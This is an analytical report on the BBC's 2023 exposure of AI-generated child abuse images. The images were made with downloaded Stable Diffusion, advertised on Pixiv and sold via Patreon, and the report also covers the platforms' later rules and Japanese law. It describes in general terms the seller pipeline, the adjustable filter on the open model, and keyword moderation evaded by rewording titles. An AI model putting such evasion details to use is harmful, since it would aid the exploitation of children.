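# The BBC's June 2023 investigation into AI-generated child abuse images advertised on Pixiv and sold through Patreon

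## What the BBC found in June 2023

On 28 June 2023 BBC News published "Illegal trade in AI child sex abuse images exposed", by Angus Crawford and Tony Smith. The article reported that people were using artificial intelligence to make life-like images of child sexual abuse and were selling them through ordinary, well-known websites. Sellers made the images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download. They advertised on Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post their work, and took payment through Patreon, an American subscription service.

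Child-protection bodies use the term "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, for images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. AI CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it shows an identifiable real child. British law treats an indecent computer-made image of a child that looks like a photograph the same as a real photograph, so the BBC could call the trade illegal even where the images were not photographs.

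### The two sites and the software

Pixiv opened in 2007. Its users post illustrations, manga (Japanese comics) and novels, and comment on one another's work. About ten weeks after the BBC's report, pixiv (2023) counted more than 98 million registered users and 131 million posted works. Nearly half of active users now use the site in a language other than Japanese, according to pixiv (2025), and a third of posts come from users outside Japan. An English-speaking buyer in Britain could therefore follow a seller on a site hosted in Japan, where sexualised drawings of children are not illegal.

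Patreon lets creators charge fans a monthly subscription to see their posts, videos or pictures. On the day of the BBC's article, DailyAI's *Pedophiles are using AI to generate images of child abuse* (2023) reported that the company had more than 250,000 creators, including celebrities, journalists and writers, and was worth about $4 billion. That valuation dates from 2021, according to Axios' *Patreon crosses $10 billion creator payment milestone* (2025). Patreon offered only paid subscriptions until 2023, when it added free memberships. It has since grown to nearly 80 million fans, according to Axios' *Patreon expands access to discovery network to grow creators' paid audiences* (2026).

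Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It learns how words relate to visual features by training on captioned images. For example, it learns what "fur" looks like on a dog, according to *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US House of Representatives by Stability AI, the British company behind the model. Competing models also do this, but Stability AI released Stable Diffusion differently, in August 2022.

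A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can inspect each request, refuse it and close the account. Midjourney and DALL-E, two competing generators, blocked requests for explicit images. Stability AI published its model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the model, so anyone could change it and run it on their own computer, where the company could not see their requests. The download included a filter, switched on by default, to screen out unwanted images. *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI's announcement, described the filter's settings as readily adjustable, so the safeguard depended on users choosing to keep it in place.

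The licence was no more effective in practice, because Stability AI could not enforce it on other people's computers. It prohibited unlawful and exploitative uses and made users responsible for legal use. DailyAI described the open version as free of filters and wrongly said it carried the Apache licence, a common set of terms that puts few conditions on use. In November 2022, Stability AI released a new version that made sexual imagery harder to produce because, Fortune (2022) reported, the company had cleaned up the training data. The change did not affect copies of the earlier version that people had already downloaded.

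### How the trade worked

Octavia Sheepshanks, a freelance journalist and researcher, had studied the subject for months before the BBC took it up. She reached the BBC through the NSPCC (the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children), a British charity. Her first-person account, *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime*, appeared in The Critic the following year. She first found sexualised pictures of children in Midjourney's public gallery, which led to an investigation with The Times. But Midjourney controls its own software, and Sheepshanks came to see it as "just the tip of the iceberg". Many more people were using variants of Stable Diffusion, and for far worse material. She hesitated to name Pixiv and Patreon in her BBC interview because she feared sending offenders there, but later decided that holding the companies to account mattered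 more.

Sheepshanks and the BBC described a three-stage trade that began with making the images. A person with an openly released model on their computer needs no other supplier, and each additional image costs almost nothing. Some creators used this to attract buyers. Sheepshanks told the BBC that they would announce, "we aim to do at least 1,000 images a month".

The seller used Pixiv to find customers. He posted pictures in groups and under hashtags, keyword labels that help users find work on a given subject. The public pictures could be milder than those for sale. Sheepshanks recalled one that its maker had advertised as a preview of a release behind the Patreon paywall. Pixiv also gave users a place to talk, and a link in the seller's profile led to the images for sale.

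The link went to a Patreon account, where sellers promised "uncensored content" to people who paid. Prices varied with the type of material, and one seller charged $8.30 a month. Patreon's ordinary subscription system collected the money and gave subscribers access to the images. The split between the two sites probably made the business harder to spot, because Pixiv staff would see the advertisement without the explicit images, and Patreon staff would have to look behind a paywall to find anything.

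In the comments under Pixiv posts, users offered one another abuse images of real children. Sheepshanks wrote in The Critic that such offers were frequent, and that users passed on contact details so they could continue in private messages. The NSPCC called this "breadcrumbing", leaving a trail on a popular website that leads other offenders to hidden illegal content. The charity described the whole network of sites as a "town square for offenders". This is perhaps the gravest part of the investigation, because it links the market in synthetic images to the circulation of images of real children being abused.

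### How firm the evidence is

The BBC's best-supported finding is that people were selling AI CSAM on Patreon. Crawford and Smith reported finding accounts that offered photo-realistic images at several prices. They observed this directly, and Patreon's response supports their report. When the BBC sent the company one example, Patreon agreed that it broke the rules and removed the account.

The BBC's one example doesn't show how large the trade was, and its report didn't say how many accounts, sales or buyers there were. A seller charging $8.30 a month would take in $83 a month from ten subscribers and $8,300 from a thousand, and the BBC published nothing to show which is more likely.

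Patreon called the example "semi realistic", while the BBC described the images on sale as photo-realistic. Both descriptions may be right, because Patreon was judging a single example and the BBC was describing a range of accounts. The distinction matters legally because, in Britain, a computer-made image that passes for a photograph falls under the law on indecent photographs, while a drawing or cartoon falls under a separate offence. Pixiv's ban of 31 May 2023, which the company cited in its reply to the BBC, covered only photo-realistic sexual depictions of minors. An image between a photograph and a drawing in realism could be the hardest kind to classify, and the only image a company is known to have examined for the BBC was of that kind.

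The claims about volume come from Sheepshanks, who spoke of a "huge flood" of images and whom DailyAI also quoted on "industrial scale distribution". She had watched these groups for months, and few outsiders can have known them better. But the figure of 1,000 images a month is second-hand. It came from sellers who were describing a target and had every reason to exaggerate to prospective subscribers. The number is plausible. In May 2024 the FBI arrested a Wisconsin man whom prosecutors accused of making such images with Stable Diffusion, and investigators reported finding more than 13,000 AI images on his laptop, many of them showing children in sexually explicit acts. One person with the software can evidently produce images on that scale, but it is unclear how many of the Pixiv sellers did.

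The offers of real abuse images also call for caution, because a comment advertising such material does not prove that the commenter had any. A journalist who followed up an offer to check would risk committing an offence. The offers themselves are well attested, since both Sheepshanks and the BBC reported them and the NSPCC recognised the pattern when Sheepshanks described it.

In its reply to the BBC, Stability AI condemned misuse in general but did not confirm that any particular image came from its model. The claim that the images were made with Stable Diffusion therefore comes from the BBC and Sheepshanks, though it is consistent with the Wisconsin case and with the main competitors blocking such requests.

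Other news outlets repeated the story within days, but their reports add almost nothing to the evidence because they took it from the BBC. A MailOnline article survives as a repost, SACPA's *Paedophiles are using AI to create and sell life-like child sexual abuse* (2023). It gives Sheepshanks's first name as Olivia and reports that the images were exchanged on Pixiv itself, whereas the BBC reported that the paid sales took place on Patreon. BBC News also interviewed Deborah Denis, head of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, who gave an expert's reaction rather than new findings. In *CEO Deborah Denis appears on BBC News*, she found the investigation shocking but "not surprising", since people who want to exploit children have always used whatever technology was available.

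### What others reported that summer

Several groups raised concerns about AI-generated child abuse images in June 2023, the month the BBC published its article. In the Daily Telegraph's *UK’s first line of defence against child abuse images faces AI threat* (2023), published on 3 June, Baroness Kidron, a child-safety campaigner in the House of Lords, said police had told her of an "explosion" in such images that year, but she gave no figure.

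Drew Harwell of the Washington Post published a longer investigation, *Generative AI complicates accountability for online child sexual exploitation* (Harwell, 2023), on 19 June. He reported thousands of AI-generated images on forums across the dark web, which people can reach only with special software. One analyst described a "predatory arms race" on those forums, driven by tools that produce a realistic picture within seconds. Harwell's story was about offenders sharing material privately among themselves. Nine days later, Crawford and Smith described sellers who had public profiles and took payment through a mainstream service. Sheepshanks has called her work with the BBC the first exposure of a thriving trade in AI CSAM on the open web, and Harwell's report does not contradict that claim.

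The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of online services, and Thorn, a nonprofit concerned with technology's role in child sexual exploitation, had meanwhile looked at why the problem was growing. Their paper, *Generative ML and CSAM*, traced the growth to the community of hobbyists and developers that had formed around openly released models. People there had made steady progress towards realistic adult pornography, and others had used the same models and techniques to make CSAM. The researchers expected content indistinguishable from photographs to become common "in the very near future". The Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, warned that the misuse was growing and would probably worsen unless many parties stepped in. This research supports the BBC's account of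 the first stage, the making of the images, but its argument does not involve Pixiv or Patreon.

The closest thing to a measurement from those weeks suggests much smaller numbers than "flood" implies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds and assesses CSAM online and has it removed, began recording AI CSAM in May 2023. Between 24 May and 30 June, IWF (2023) investigated 29 reports of web addresses and confirmed AI CSAM at seven. "We are not currently seeing these images in huge numbers," said Susie Hargreaves, then the IWF's chief executive, but she warned that criminals could soon produce them in unprecedented quantities.

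The IWF's count of seven addresses is compatible with other sources' descriptions of a flood or an explosion, because a single address can hold many images. The IWF was also working from reports to its hotline, and members of the public are unlikely to come across a page behind a Patreon paywall. Still, of these sources, only the IWF had a method and a count. The safest reading is that in June 2023 the trade was real and easy to find for someone who knew where to look, and that its size was unknown.

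In October, IWF's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* gave a fuller count from a different setting, a dark-web forum devoted to child abuse. Analysts examined 11,108 AI images that users had shared there and confirmed that 2,978, about 27%, broke British law. They judged 2,562 of those realistic enough for the law to treat them like real abuse photographs. Since only about a quarter of the images examined from such a forum met the legal test, a Pixiv seller's thousand images a month may not all have been illegal. But most of the illegal forum images were photo-realistic, as the BBC had described the images on Patreon. Offenders have since moved on to video. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, though the rise depends partly on where the charity's analysts looked.

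## How Pixiv, Patreon and Stability AI responded

Pixiv and Patreon told the BBC that they had banned the images before the report appeared. Stability AI said it supported the police against people who misuse its products. Readers can check Pixiv's and Patreon's replies against the companies' own notices, which also show what changed afterwards.

### Pixiv's ban of 31 May 2023

Pixiv told the BBC that it had banned photo-realistic sexual depictions of minors on 31 May, four weeks before the BBC published its article. According to MailOnline, Pixiv also said it had strengthened its monitoring. MailOnline added that the ban's effect was unclear.

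In its notice of that day, pixiv (2023) described a smaller change. The guidelines now prohibited sexual content involving real minors, or "photo-realistic depictions of minors that could be mistaken for real persons". Pixiv said it had "clarified the clause" on this subject, but had "added a clause" against using AI to copy other creators' work. This difference in wording implies that a clause on sexual content involving minors already existed. The notice prints the old wording next to the new for some other changes but not for this one, so it doesn't show how much the earlier clause covered.

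Most of the notice was about other problems, mainly people using AI to imitate an artist's style or flood the site with pictures. But it also included a broader rule for illustrations that banned any photo-realistic image "that can be interpreted as sexual content", whatever the age of the person shown. In theory this made moderation easier, because staff didn't have to decide whether a synthetic person was 16 or 20.

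Pixiv had rules on realistic imagery even earlier. Its *Notice of revision of Service Master Terms of Use* (2022) announced a list of "Prohibited Items" that took effect on 15 December 2022. The list applied to paid transactions on Pixiv's online shop BOOTH, its commissioning service pixiv Requests, and pixivFANBOX, where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. It barred offensive items so realistic that a viewer might worry a living victim had been involved. Automaton West's *pixiv defines what their ban against offensive or illegal content actually means* reported that Pixiv's examples included the sexual exploitation of minors. Pixiv could delete an item, close the account or block its payment methods. On any plain reading, the rule covered photo-realistic AI images of child abuse, although the notice did not mention AI.

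These rules did little against the trade the BBC described, because the sellers collected their money on Patreon. The list of prohibited items covered sales through Pixiv's own services, and Pixiv later clarified that the list did not apply to works posted on the main site, where the sellers advertised. Pixiv also had some warning that people used the site this way. The Automaton West writer had regularly seen obscene photographs on Pixiv alongside price lists, though moderators quickly removed most of them.

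Pixiv's reply to the BBC was accurate but incomplete. Pixiv had some form of the ban before 31 May, and it deserves credit for that policy. But sellers were still finding customers there while the ban was in place, so a missing rule cannot explain the trade.

### AI work on pixivFANBOX

Three weeks before the May notice, Pixiv had banned all AI-generated work from pixivFANBOX. Automaton West's *pixiv to tackle the issue of AI art misuse* (2023) dates the announcement to 10 May and quotes Pixiv saying the ban would last "for the time being". Pixiv gave a commercial reason in its statement, which Siliconera reproduced. It complained that people were using AI only to produce content quickly and profit from it, against the purpose of a service meant to support creators.

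Pixiv extended the ban to Requests on 12 May. It explained that customers had begun sending the same request to several AI sellers and cancelling the others as soon as one accepted (pixiv, 2023). Pineda (2023), in *DLsite, Ci-en, pixiv FANBOX, Fantia Ban AI-Generated Content*, counted four Japanese sites that banned or restricted AI work within two days, all "temporarily". Pixiv did not give child protection as a reason for either ban.

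The FANBOX ban still affected the trade by closing Pixiv's own subscription service to anyone openly selling AI images. It may have led some sellers to move to Patreon, but nobody has published evidence of this, and Sheepshanks had been following the trade for months. Pixiv continued to allow AI images on its main site as long as users labelled them.

On 30 May Pixiv also stopped automatically placing links to a creator's FANBOX page beside each of their pictures. The links had shown many people prohibited items before FANBOX staff could find and remove them, pixiv (2023) wrote. Pixiv therefore knew of the problem a month before the BBC's article. Creators could still add a FANBOX link by hand, and the change did not affect links to Patreon.

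### Wider rules in April 2024

On 10 April 2024 Pixiv extended its ban on photographs and photo-realistic images "that can be interpreted as sexual content" to all photographs and photo-realistic images. The change confused users, and five days later pixiv (2024) explained it. The company said that some realistic images of minors seem harmless at first and become sexual only in context. It also wanted to stop other realistic fakes, such as images of politicians under arrest or battles that never happened. It said it had always deleted such posts when it found them, but under the old wording "we did not have sufficient basis to justify our actions".

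That admission is relevant to the BBC's investigation because Sheepshanks had described public previews that were milder than the images for sale, and a rule against sexual content is hardest to apply to a mild preview. Pixiv's moderators had only a weak basis for removing such advertisements for more than ten months after the ban that Pixiv cited to the BBC.

Pixiv declined to publish its test for photo-realism, saying people would use it to probe the limits. It added that artists could still work in hyperrealist styles. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't know how Pixiv would judge borderline cases, including the "semi realistic" image that Patreon had examined for the BBC.

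Later that month Pixiv introduced separate rules for the United States and the United Kingdom. 404 Media's *Manga Site Blocks Adult Content, But Only for US and UK Users* reported that from 25 April, accounts with their region set to either country could no longer use the site for several kinds of sexual content, including sexualised depictions of minors. Pixiv took part of the wording from the Miller test, which American courts use to decide whether material is obscene. 404 Media connected the change to tightening laws in both countries, and Britain had passed its Online Safety Act six months earlier. The restrictions appear to cover drawings that are lawful in Japan, so Pixiv applied a stricter standard to British users than to Japanese ones. However, the restrictions depended on the region recorded in the account, so they did not apply to a seller with a Japanese account.

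### Payment companies and the removals of 2026

Pixiv had cited the rules of international card brands when it announced its list of prohibited items in 2022. Sites that sell subscriptions depend on payment processors to handle transactions, and both the site and the processor have to meet conditions set by card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. If a processor or card network withdraws, the site immediately loses customers.

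Around 25 September 2026, Pixiv began notifying artists on pixivFANBOX that it had suspended their posts. Amber V (2026), in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*, quoted the usual message, in which Pixiv said it had acted "following a notice from our payment processor". Some of the posts were three or four years old and had drawn no earlier objection.

Pixiv made these suspensions under "Items Requiring Revision", the other category it had created in 2022. That category covers drawings and other non-realistic work, and creators can usually restore a post by changing it. The suspensions are therefore weak evidence of whether Pixiv had become better at finding AI CSAM, which falls under its outright prohibitions.

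Artists complained that Pixiv was judging words instead of pictures. One had lost a comic for "excessive violence" although it contained no bloodshed, and suspected that words such as "organs" and "corpse" in its description were to blame. Another reported that changing the title or tags sometimes got a post approved. In *再び浮上した「クレカ表現規制問題」*, a column on card companies and free expression, the manga artist サダタロー (Sadatarō, 2026) passed on users' reports that the filter had caught the Japanese words for "calorie" and "celery" because both contain a flagged word. He argued that private companies should not be able to suppress lawful art.

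These are artists' own accounts, and Pixiv has not published how it chose the posts. If the accounts are right, the method was poorly suited to the problem the BBC had exposed, because it removed harmless work and a seller could avoid it by rewording a title.

Two months later, pixivFANBOX stopped accepting Mastercard for creators whose work it classes as adult. The change took effect on 25 November, and existing Mastercard subscriptions to those creators were to lapse at the December renewal (Amber V, 2026, *pixiv FANBOX partially discontinues Mastercard support*). Visa, American Express and the Japanese network JCB still worked. Fans could no longer use a Mastercard through PayPal even to support all-ages creators, according to *「pixivFANBOX」、成人向けクリエイターへの支援でMastercardの取り扱いを終了* (鬼火 [Onibi], 2026).

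It is hard for outsiders to tell who demanded what. Pixiv blamed a "payment processor" for the September suspensions and did not name a card network. Mastercard had rejected similar accusations the year before, after the game shop Steam withdrew some adult titles. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) stated that the company allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to prevent unlawful ones, "including illegal adult content". A processor that fears breaking that condition may well ask for more than the network's rules require, and a website may remove more than the processor asked for, in which case each company can truthfully say that it did not order the final result.

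### What Patreon had banned, and when

Patreon removed the account that the BBC showed it and said that it already banned AI-generated images of this kind. Two months later, on 28 August 2023, Patreon's *A mid-year update from our Policy team* (2023) announced "our first AI-related additions to our Community Guidelines". Patreon said that one of these additions reinforced its ban on depictions of sexualised minors "by extending this policy" to depictions made with AI or other computer tools.

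The two statements seem to conflict. If the August additions were the first to deal with AI, the guidelines in force in June did not mention AI-generated images of minors. A company also does not normally say it is extending a rule to something the rule already covers. In the same list, Patreon said it had "clarified" its position on lifelike AI pornography, which suggests it saw the change on minors as larger.

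A general ban on sexualised depictions of minors can cover AI images without naming the technology, and Patreon removed the account in June. Most likely, moderators were already applying the general rule to AI images and Patreon put this in writing in August, so the August notice does not show that Patreon misled the BBC. The timing also does not prove that the BBC prompted the change. Patreon had consulted more than 3,300 creators about AI earlier that year, so it would probably have made some revision anyway.

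A Patreon moderator described the company's procedure to INHOPE, an international association of CSAM-reporting hotlines, in *Patreon's notice & takedown procedure*. After a report, staff review the creator's page and any linked accounts. If they find CSAM, they remove the creator and notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. The moderator gave a target of 12 hours for cases involving minors. That is quick, but the process starts with a report, and the people who can see behind a seller's paywall are mostly his customers, so Patreon's automated detection matters more here than how fast it answers complaints.

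### Patreon's later rules on realism and age

Patreon tightened its rules on synthetic sexual images in stages, partly because of the card networks. In March 2024 it stopped supporting creators who offered AI tools for making sexually explicit images. Patreon's *Mid-year 2024 developments from the Policy Team* (2024) attributed this to "updated credit card network guidelines". Payment processors' requirements also led Patreon to introduce a form on which adult creators record the consent of everyone who appears in their work. Patreon did not cite the card networks as a reason for its rules on minors, so their influence on those rules can only be inferred.

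In September 2024, Patreon announced in *Mid-year 2024 policy updates, shaped by your feedback* (2024) that sexual AI images that look real must depict actual people who have documented their consent. Creators could still post AI-generated adult work that was plainly drawn or animated. Patreon also replaced the word "photorealistic" with "hyperrealistic" in its rules, including those on minors, and listed the features it would look for, such as natural lighting, detailed skin texture and human anatomy.

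Patreon wrote this rule for adult work, but it also helps against AI CSAM. An invented person has no date of birth, so a seller could always claim that a realistic synthetic figure was 18. That defence no longer worked once Patreon required a real, consenting adult behind every such image. Enforcement came later than the rule, as Patreon planned to start contacting affected creators only in early 2025.

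Moderators also have to judge the ages of drawn and animated characters, who have no real age. In December 2025 Patreon (2025) proposed new wording on minors, including a more explicit ban on AI-generated or digitally altered depictions. The final version took effect on 16 March 2026. Characters in illustrated adult works must now be "unmistakably interpreted to be adults", according to Patreon's *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026). Moderators consider the character's physical features, the title, description and tags, and any objects or settings associated with childhood. The word "unmistakably" puts the burden on the creator, because a work fails if a moderator cannot tell whether a character is an adult. Pixiv has no comparable rule for its Japanese users, who may lawfully post drawings that Patreon would remove.

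The March update also repeated that nudity and sexual activity must stay behind the paywall. This rule protects people who come across a page by accident but makes reports from non-subscribers less likely.

### Patreon's enforcement figures

Patreon has published yearly figures since 2024, but it does not count AI images separately. Its child protection category, "Teen Safety", also covers matters such as pages that feature teenage models.

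| Teen Safety at Patreon | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| User reports reviewed | not published | 21,543 |
| Creators Patreon acted against | 2,629 | not published as one figure |
| Posts or other items acted on | no breakdown | 213 |
| Accounts suspended | no breakdown | 415 |
| Accounts removed | no breakdown | 2,988 |

For 2023, Patreon (2024) gave one number for creators in each policy area. For 2024, Patreon (2025) counted separate actions instead, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing. Teen Safety led to more account removals in 2024 than any other policy, and removal was by far the most common penalty under it. The policy areas add up to 5,035 removals, but Patreon's stated total for the year is 6,630. Its note on double counting does not explain this gap, because double counting would make the sum higher than the total.

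Across all its policies, Patreon reviewed 38,324 pages in 2023, 71,022 in 2024 and 103,041 creators in 2025. Enforcement figures depend on both how much abuse there is and how much of it the company finds, so this increase does not show that abuse nearly tripled. If 1,000 accounts break a rule every year, a company that finds a fifth of them reports 200 cases. If better software lets it find two-fifths the next year, it reports 400, even though the same number of accounts broke the rule.

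Patreon's explanations mostly concern wider detection. It attributed the 2024 rise mainly to moderating new features. For 2025, Patreon (2026) cited broader automated detection, better record-keeping and the first full year of moderating chats and comments. Actions against individual items rose from 6,232 to 66,434 that year, while account removals fell by about half, to 3,165. This divergence is easier to explain by a change in what Patreon checked than by a change in users' behaviour. AI CSAM on the site may still have increased, but to detect that, Patreon would need to check a random sample of pages in the same way each year.

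The reports also show that foreign police made little use of Patreon's formal channel for requesting user information. In 2023 the company received 14 requests from agencies outside the United States, none of them British, and judged that none met its legal criteria. It recorded no valid foreign requests in 2024 and no foreign requests at all in 2025. British police may still have received leads from Patreon, because the company reports abuse material to NCMEC, which passes information to forces abroad.

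### Stability AI and the copies already downloaded

Stability AI, which had no seller's account to close, told the BBC that it did not tolerate CSAM and would "strongly support law enforcement efforts" against people who misused its products. Its statement, like its licence, placed responsibility on the user.

Fortune (2023) reported in December that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. Developers had used this index of more than five billion online images and captions to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The observatory worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other charities to pass the original links to the police. LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, temporarily withdrew its datasets just before the observatory published its findings.

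The finding meant that the makers of image generators might have trained them on photographs of real victims. It does not show that those photographs are why Stable Diffusion could be misused. They made up less than one in a million of the entries, and the researchers studied the index without testing how any one image affected the model.

In April 2024 Stability AI joined Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies in signing safety commitments organised by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. They promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce it, and to consider child safety before releasing new ones. These promises address the right stages of development and could make future models much harder to abuse.

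These measures cannot change a model that is already on someone's computer. Withdrawing LAION-5B could not do so either, because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on it and kept what it had learned. Offenders with a downloaded copy can still make as many images as they like "offline, with no opportunity for detection", according to an IWF report quoted by TechInformed.

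## What Japanese law covers and what it leaves out

Japan's child pornography law protects real children and has no exemption for drawings. It can cover a computer graphic that closely reproduces a real girl, but it does not cover a picture of a child who never existed, even if the picture looks exactly like a photograph. A separate obscenity law applies regardless of the age of the person shown, and it covers some of the drawings that the first law misses. Crawford and Smith were therefore only roughly right when they told BBC readers that sharing sexualised cartoons and drawings of children is not illegal in Japan, where Pixiv is based.

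### The 1999 statute and its 2014 amendment

The *Act on Regulation and Punishment of Acts Relating to Child Prostitution* (1999), in the government's official translation on Japanese Law Translation, defines a child as "a person under 18 years of age". It uses the term "child pornography" for a photograph, electronic record or other medium that visibly depicts a child in a sexual act, in sexual touching, or naked in a sexually arousing way. This wording doesn't rule out drawings, but the child depicted must be a person, and a comic character isn't one.

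Mayumi Moriyama, one of the politicians behind the law, read it the same way in her guide to it. She explained that "child" meant a real child and that the law, unlike some foreign laws, had no express provision on simulated pornography. The defence lawyer Toru Okumura quotes her in his slides *日本法の児童ポルノの児童性・実在性の立証* (2025), on how to prove that a child in an image is real and under 18. Moriyama said that whether the law covered composites, such as a real child's head on a computer-made body, depended on the case. A composite could count if it showed most of a real child's body and someone had added only the missing parts. This left it unclear for the next quarter of a century whether a real face on an invented body counted.

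The penalties depend mainly on who receives the material. Supplying it to one person carries up to three years in prison or a ¥3 million fine. Supplying it to the public, or to many people, carries up to five years in prison, a ¥5 million fine, or both. Making or keeping it for either purpose carries the same penalty as supplying it.

Until 2014, national law did not punish people who kept child abuse images only for themselves. An amendment that year set a penalty of up to one year in prison or a ¥1 million fine for possession "for the purpose of satisfying one's sexual curiosity", which applied from a year later. It also narrowed the rule on nudity to images that exhibit or emphasise sexual parts of the body. But the Diet, Japan's parliament, did not change the definition of a child, so comics, animation and games about invented children stayed outside the law, as *An Analysis of the Japanese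 viewpoint on regulatory policy* notes. Computer graphics of invented children, however realistic, also stayed outside it.

The statute places a weaker duty on online services, which must "endeavor" to cooperate with investigators and to stop child pornography from spreading but face no penalty for failing. That duty covers only child pornography as the statute defines it, so Pixiv's ban on photo-realistic depictions of minors went further than this law required.

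### The Supreme Court's decision of January 2020

The leading case involved images made years before AI could generate them. A designer had sold two collections of computer graphics showing naked girls, 34 images in all, and prosecutors argued that he had worked from photographs of real children. In March 2016, the Tokyo District Court convicted him over only three of the images and found sales of ¥4,410 proved. Masaki Ueda's case note *刑事判例研究19* gives the sentence as one year in prison, suspended for three years, and a fine of ¥300,000.

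Most of the prosecution failed because prosecutors had to prove, for each image, that the girl in the source photograph existed, that she had been under 18, and that the graphic depicted her. A doctor had estimated ages from physical development. The court gave this method limited weight because some adults have the physique it associates with children and because the photographs might have been retouched.

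On appeal, the Tokyo High Court (2017) acquitted the designer of supplying one of the two collections and reduced his sentence to the ¥300,000 fine. It also approved a test under which a graphic depicts a real child if an ordinary person would recognise the two as the same. The pose did not have to match the photograph, because a recognisable likeness was enough to violate the child's rights.

The Supreme Court dismissed his final appeal on 27 January 2020, a date given in the Japanese text of its decision. The fine, worth about $2,700, therefore stood, as Mateo (2020), in *Supreme Court of Japan*, reported. The English version, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2017 (A) 242*, has two holdings:

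1. Child pornography must depict a real child, and an image of a child who is not real does not count.
2. The person depicted does not have to be under 18 when someone makes the image.

The second holding mattered because the source photographs came from books first published between 1982 and 1984, so the girls in them were adults by the time the designer made his graphics in 2009. In a concurring opinion, Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi wrote that recording a real child's sexual image is itself exploitation, that showing it to others can exploit the child again, and that the child's interest in preventing this does not end at 18. His reasoning does not extend to invented children, who have no such interest.

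The decision interpreted the statute as it stood before the 2014 amendment. The amendment kept the same definition of a child, so the requirement of a real child almost certainly still applies.

### How obscenity law reaches drawings

Article 175 of the Penal Code bans distributing or publicly displaying obscene material, expressly including drawings and electronic records. Offenders face up to two years in prison, a fine of up to ¥2.5 million, or both. In 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's conviction over an erotic comic, confirming that the ban can apply to manga.

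In July 2020 the Supreme Court applied Article 175 to a file of three-dimensional data that an artist had sent to her supporters. The lawyer 中山 (Nakayama, 2023) reproduces the court's summary in *刑法175条のわいせつな電磁的記録に該当する…*. The court held that when a file contains visual information, judges should look only at what it shows once displayed, including any artistic quality that softens its sexual effect. The artist's wish to change attitudes to the body did not excuse her. By the same reasoning, a seller of AI images could not escape liability by arguing that he had sent customers data instead of pictures.

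Article 175 is still a poor substitute for a child-protection law. It does not distinguish by age, so an explicit drawing of a child is the same offence as one of an adult. Japanese publishers usually avoid prosecution by obscuring the genitals, and a sexualised drawing of a child censored in this way can be lawful. The article also does not punish merely keeping obscene material at home. The sellers the BBC found on Patreon promised "uncensored content", which is the kind most likely to violate Article 175 if the seller works from Japan.

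### Four kinds of image

| Image | Child pornography law | How settled is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A drawing of an invented child | Does not apply | Settled |
| A photo-realistic AI image of an invented child | Does not apply | Settled in principle, difficult to prove |
| An AI alteration of a real child's photograph | Applies, according to a 2026 ruling | Limits disputed |
| An image from a model trained on real abuse images | Probably does not apply unless a real child is recognisable | Untested |

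Article 175 can apply to all four if someone distributes the image and it is explicit enough.

The BBC's statement was about drawings of invented children, and it is correct for those drawings except where they are obscene. What the BBC found on sale was closer to photo-realistic images. Because the Supreme Court's test is whether the child is real, not how realistic the picture looks, Japanese law treats a photo-realistic image of an invented child like a drawing, while British law treats it like a photograph.

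Prosecutors must also prove that a photo-realistic image shows a real child, and a person who holds genuine abuse photographs can claim that a computer made them. In slides from before the first AI prosecution, Okumura warned that both the age and the existence of a child would be hard to prove for AI images. As generators improve, the need to prove that a child is real could make the law harder to enforce even in cases of genuine abuse.

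The leading case on altered photographs comes from Nagoya, where a primary-school teacher sent photographs of two pupils to someone who used an AI image-editing website to make nude images of them. Police had considered the law difficult to apply to deepfakes, according to The Star's *Sexual deepfakes face first crackdown; Nagoya teacher referred to prosecutors, Indicted* (2025). In this case, they reasoned that the images were child pornography because the victims could be identified from their faces. Prosecutors indicted the teacher for possession on 5 December 2025, in the first prosecution of its kind in Japan.

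The Nagoya District Court agreed with them on 4 June 2026, as Jiji Press's *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* (2026) reported. It sentenced the teacher to three and a half years in prison, while prosecutors had asked for six. The sentence is weak evidence of how severely courts will treat AI images, because possession carries at most one year and the man was also on trial over secretly taken images of minors.

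One district court's ruling does not bind other courts, and it is unclear how much of a real child an image must contain. Ueda, who had written about the designer's case, told the Yomiuri newspaper that the Nagoya prosecution challenged the premise of the law. He thought it could help prevent the misuse of children's photographs but feared it could blur the line between child pornography and creative work. The Star's *Ex-teacher indicted for possessing deepfake child pornography in Japan* (2025) reports his proposed limit, that the generated face should be identical to the one in the original image. This would protect artists who draw an imaginary child with a passing resemblance to someone, but it might also let an offender escape by altering the face slightly. The High Court's test of whether an ordinary person would recognise the child seems better suited to such cases.

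Japanese law is harder to apply to an image from a model trained on real abuse photographs. The legal test is whether the finished image depicts a particular child, and such a model usually blends what it has learned from a very large number of pictures. If an ordinary person could recognise a victim, the case would resemble the Nagoya one, but otherwise prosecutors would have little basis for a charge, even though Justice Yamaguchi's concern about repeated exploitation might seem to extend to the real children abused to make the training photographs. The statute is also hard to apply to the model file, because nothing in it is visible until someone uses it. Anyone who kept the original abuse photographs could still be charged with possessing them.

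### Arrests and police figures

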